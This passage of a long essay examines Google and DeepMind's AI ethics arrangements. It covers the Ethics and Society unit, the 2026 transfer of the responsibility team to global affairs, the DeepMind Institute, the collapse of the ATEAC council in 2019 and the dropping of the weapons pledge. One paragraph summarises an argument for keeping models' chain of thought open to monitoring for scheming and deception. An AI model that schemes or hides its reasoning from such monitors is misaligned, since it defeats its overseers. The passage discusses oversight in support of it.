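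The advertised bioethicist job was more closely tied to DeepMind's own projects than anything in the launch post. The bioethicist would analyse the benefits and risks of life sciences research, make recommendations mainly to DeepMind's teams, and help to put safeguards in place. *Safety and Ethics* likewise describes ethicists working closely with the AI researchers. By May 2022, the company also had a leadership group from several disciplines that advised on its work (DeepMind, 2022).

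DeepMind most likely absorbed the unit gradually into its ordinary staff. If so, the ethicists may have gained influence over projects while their work became less visible to the public. An internal recommendation can change an experiment before it starts, which a published paper rarely does, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed it.

The fellows had a smaller role in this arrangement. *Safety and Ethics* mentions "outside experts" but no fellows, and the advertisement refers only to internal and external experts. One fellow, Manyika, later joined Google as a senior executive.

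### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

By the summer of 2026 Google DeepMind had a responsibility team of about 90 people. None of the reports on it traces the team to the 2017 unit, and its work was different. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), summarising an article by Erin Woo in The Wall Street Journal, says that the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Such testing is much closer to oversight than public lectures are, because it can reveal a reason not to release a model.

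In late August, Woo, who had seen the internal email announcing the change, reported that Google was moving the team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which runs its lobbying and public policy. The move was part of a wider reorganisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), and came within weeks of Hassabis giving up the day-to-day running of the laboratory.

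Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, they also feared that threats would be harder to detect. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

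Two years earlier, in April 2024, Google had argued for almost the reverse when it moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind. The move was "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. The staff who objected in 2026 were making the same point about being near the models. Google might reasonably answer that it was already centralising some of this work in 2024, when it moved other responsibility teams into a company-wide trust and safety group.

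Their worry about access seems more serious than their worry about independence. The move to global affairs would take them from working for people who wanted to release the models to working for people who have to defend the models to governments. Either employer might prefer a mild report. (The Ethics and Society unit had also been close to policy work, since Harding came from Google's policy staff.) But a team that learns about a new capability late will test for it late, whoever is in charge. Google could deal with much of the access problem by giving the team a written right to test every model before release and to see the developers' own results.

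### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers from both companies and elsewhere. Its directors are Hassabis, Manyika and Legg, who is also the managing editor. Manyika is a personal link between the institute and the Ethics and Society unit, but neither Curi's article nor *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) presents the institute as the unit's successor.

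The unit and the institute both study how AI will affect society and invite outsiders to contribute. They differ most obviously in who has a formal role. The unit had six fellows from outside the company, while all three of the institute's directors hold posts at Google or its parent. Manyika was an outsider in 2017 and is now Google's president of research, labs, technology and society.

The first essays on the DeepMind Institute's website include one by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas on eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption. In another, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan discuss chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. They argue that developers must try to keep this reasoning open to inspection, because people can monitor it for scheming and deception. The argument applies to Google as much as to its competitors, since Google also builds such models.

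But Google has not committed to following the advice. A disclaimer on the site describes the essays as "conversation starters" that should not be taken as the company's official view. This gives researchers room to disagree with their employer, and the directors expect contributors to disagree with one another. How much room they have will depend largely on Legg, the managing editor. An essay criticising a Google decision, such as the transfer of the responsibility team, would be a good test of this.

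The institute's launch essay sets a demanding standard for AGI, defining it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and reports that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks. Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived. If the Review Agreement that Hodson described is still in force and defines AGI in a similar way, its 2014 Ethics Board has nothing to control yet. But the essay predicts that the remaining gaps will close "soon".

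## Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, 2019

In March 2019, a few months after removing DeepMind's medical division from the review panel's oversight, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). This outside council would advise the whole company, not just DeepMind, on applying its AI Principles. Google ended it nine days later, before it had met.

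Google wrote its AI Principles in response to staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It let its Maven contract lapse, and in June 2018 it published seven objectives for its AI, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. It also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose violated international law and human rights. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

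These rules required a lot of interpretation. For example, Google could proceed with a potentially harmful technology if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", but it did not say who would check that judgment. Evan Selinger, one of the two writers who had puzzled over DeepMind's secret board in 2014, thought the principles were flexible enough that Google would not have to make any real sacrifice. He was among the dozen experts interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*.

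### What Google announced

On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker named the council's eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Walker was Google's president of global affairs, the department that took over DeepMind's responsibility team in 2026. Five members were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-processing researcher De Kai, the AI ethics specialist Joanna Bryson and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran the drone company Trumbull; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

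The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, to consider problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions and encouraged members to share general lessons in their own work. The report would have been Google's, whereas the DeepMind Health reviewers wrote their own.

Walker did not explain how Google had chosen the members. He did not say they had a right to see projects or documents, and he did not commit Google to answering or following their advice.

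Google may have settled some of this privately. Bryson (2019) says in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that the council would have spent a whole day of its first meeting "stress testing" a draft policy on face recognition, a technology that seemed to disturb the Google staff she spoke to. That day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from her.

After the council ended, she asked Google what it had wanted from her. Staff told her they had looked for people from a broad range of backgrounds who knew things Google did not. They also wanted members who would criticise bluntly but be polite enough to listen and change their minds. These are sensible criteria, and it is a pity that Google did not publish them on 26 March. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that the public reaction might have been different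 if Google had given more context.

### The nine days

Acquisti was the first to withdraw, announcing on Twitter on Saturday 30 March that he had declined the invitation because the council was not "the right forum" for him to do this work. He did not mention James, and he refused to elaborate when the Associated Press asked, according to O'Brien and Lerman in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*.

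By then Google employees were arguing about James on internal message boards. Her critics cited the Heritage Foundation's positions on climate change and immigration, and a recent tweet attacking "the radical redefining of sex". On Monday 1 April a group called Googlers Against Transphobia and Hate published a letter demanding her removal. More than 170 employees had signed when Boing Boing's *Citing transphobic policies, 172+ googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation* (2019) reported it. The organisers counted over 1,600 by Tuesday evening, and a copy of the letter held by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre credits it to 2,476 Googlers. Common Dreams (2019) reported that more than 300 people outside the company also signed.

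Gibbens was the subject of a separate petition, according to a Vox article excerpted in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* (pbokelly, 2019). Her appointment revived the dispute over military work that the AI Principles were meant to settle.

Two members publicly explained why they were staying. Floridi had not known who the other members would be when he agreed to join, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). He called the invitation to James "a grave error" and recommended that Google remove her, but thought it better to try to make a difference before resigning. Bryson defended staying by saying, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people."

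On 4 April, Google told Vox that it was ending the council. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) prints the statement in full. Google said that ATEAC "can't function as we wanted" in "the current environment", and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions. Google did not mention James or the petition in the statement.

Acquisti is the only appointee on record as having withdrawn, although Mallaby writes in his book on Hassabis that several did. Boing Boing had made the same mistake on 1 April, when it reported that "other members" had quit in protest, though the letter it quoted mentions only one professor. James still wanted to serve.

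### The argument over James

One of the petitioners' two objections to James concerned her influence on the technology. They wrote that AI's potential harms "are not evenly distributed" and tend to fall on groups that have long faced discrimination. An automated system is most likely to misjudge the people its designers understand least, who plausibly include transgender people and immigrants. The petitioners wanted representatives of vulnerable groups at the centre of decisions. Google had instead chosen the head of an organisation that, as The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation* reports, was lobbying against legal protections for LGBTQ people. The concern was relevant to the council's work because face recognition was first on its agenda.

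The other objection was that a seat on the council would make her views respectable, whatever she said there. This objection is stronger because it does not depend on Google taking the council's advice. One adviser among eight, without a vote on any product, could hardly have made Google's software discriminatory, but by giving her a seat, the company would have been telling its transgender employees that reasonable advisers differ about their standing.

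Defenders of political breadth also had a reasonable case. Google's products reach people of every political opinion, and a council that appealed only to Google's own staff would have had trouble persuading anyone else. James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, says she took the invitation as a sign that Google wanted to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly, at a time when conservatives suspected it of skewing search results. She wanted other members to test her thinking. As a black woman who had helped integrate a white school at the age of 12, she resented being called a bigot. Bryson, who describes herself as a liberal, also thought political diversity made sense, and that including James was possibly "the least worst option" if Google wanted global influence.

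Some employees defended the choice of James more cynically, as a way to placate conservatives in Washington. If that was the reason, it weakens the case for breadth, since a member chosen to please politicians might know nothing useful about AI. Google attributed the choice to "diversity of thought", but did not say what James would add to a discussion of face recognition. Google could also have had both kinds of breadth by appointing a conservative with a less hostile record on gay and transgender people, or by adding members from the groups the petitioners had in mind.

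### Who ended the debate

Mallaby blames the activists, who in his view made debate impossible. James makes a similar but angrier argument, writing that Google gave in to "the mentality of a rage mob". This criticism has some merit. The petitioners wanted James removed and did not ask for a chance to question her, while the two council members who publicly disagreed with her politics were both ready to sit down with her. Bryson believed that everyone would be less safe without the council, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked it.

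The petitioners asked Google to remove one member, James, not to abolish the council. Google could have kept her and explained why, or replaced her and gone ahead in April. Keeping her would have meant a long dispute with its staff, and dropping her would have angered conservatives in the same fortnight that President Trump met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to discuss "political fairness". Closing the council may have looked like a way to avoid choosing, but James's article shows that it did not work very well.

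Bryson criticized Google, although she had more reason than most to resent the protest. She had assumed that a company with so many clever people would have a process for "either communicating or improving decisions". Instead, she told Forbes in a remark that Business Insider repeated, it had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves". The activists made the debate unpleasant and damaging for Google, but Google decided to end it.

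### Whether the council could have mattered

Some critics thought the row over James was beside the point. The day before the closure, Vox had argued that the council was badly designed. It called membership an "unpaid, toothless position" and said eight part-time advisers could not, in four meetings, understand everything Google was doing, let alone give detailed guidance on it. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its own work on Project Maven, told the Associated Press that companies with oversight bodies that cannot restrain them seem to be "doing it for the press of it all". Others wanted the council to have the authority to reject projects.

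Bryson replies that the critics misunderstood what Google had set up, because ATEAC was an advisory council on technology and "not an ethics board". Google meant it to bring in people who thought differently from its staff, not to control the company. Such a group could manage a day spent criticising one draft policy.

Advice can be useful without a veto. DeepMind Health's reviewers had no veto, but they could inspect the company's work and publish what they found, and they got it to change its app. ATEAC's members, by contrast, could have offered opinions only on what Google chose to show them, and the public would have read Google's summary.

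This weakness may help explain why the dispute was about James. Google had published the names of the eight members but very little about what they would do, so people could judge little besides who the members were. The weakness does not explain why the council ended so soon, since many weak committees last for years.

### The choices Google left open

Four years later, *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) set out five things a company has to decide about a board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. They cite ATEAC as a failure and attribute the resistance it met to its "disputable members". But of the five choices, Google had largely made only the one about membership, and it had not said how it picked people.

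The paper's options for a board's responsibilities include overseeing model releases, reviewing how a company manages risk, and giving whistleblowers someone to approach. ATEAC's task was closest to another option, interpreting a company's ethics principles. According to the paper, this works better when the principles are public and the board's interpretation is binding. Google's principles were public, but Walker did not say what would happen if the council thought a project violated them, or whether members could raise a project that Google had not put on the agenda.

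He was equally vague about structure. An outside board can be a separate legal body with a contract, so that it doesn't depend entirely on the company's goodwill. Google described no such body, and it was able to end ATEAC with a short statement. Walker also didn't say whether the eight members would vote, seek consensus or simply talk, and he mentioned no staff or budget. Schuett and colleagues warn that a part-time board may lack the time to review a company's risk management properly, and ATEAC's schedule was only four days a year.

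Their paper lists options with arguments for and against each, but it doesn't test which ones work. A better charter also would not have made James acceptable to the petitioners. Members can matter without formal power if they have served long enough to understand what they are objecting to. An ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, had been operating for three years when nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022, after the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. ATEAC's members had not yet seen anything to resign over except the council's own membership.

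### What came afterwards

Google does not appear to have created another standing council of named outsiders. It relied on internal review, which it had intended ATEAC to complement. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, while other reviewers examine the products built on them. An AGI Futures Council makes recommendations on AGI to Google's management and Alphabet's board, and its members are themselves senior managers and members of that board.

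Google still involves outsiders. Before releasing Gemini 3, it gave the British government's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. These testers could examine an actual model, which Google never promised ATEAC. However, testing a model for dangerous abilities does not determine who should be allowed to buy it.

In February 2025 Google replaced its AI Principles with three broad commitments, to bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis and James Manyika, the former Ethics and Society fellow, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, and that democracies should lead its development amid global competition and work with companies to support national security. They did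 not mention that Google had dropped its pledge against weapons and surveillance uses.

Google still promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025), and it still weighs benefits against risks. It removed the part that outsiders could most easily check, because anyone can ask whether a product is a weapon, but only Google knows how it has weighed the product's benefits. ATEAC might not have prevented the change, since its term covered only 2019, but a successor could have asked for an explanation before the new version came out.

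Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon lets the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, under the agreement, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them said that Google must also remove safeguards that block lawful government actions.

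A heading in *Why I left Google DeepMind* says Hassabis insisted that the AI principles "haven't changed". Google changed them in February 2025, so his claim is true only if he meant since then.

Google kept its Pentagon deal although about a thousand people signed a letter against it. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining position. The former employee also said that organising had become harder because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier revolt. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts.
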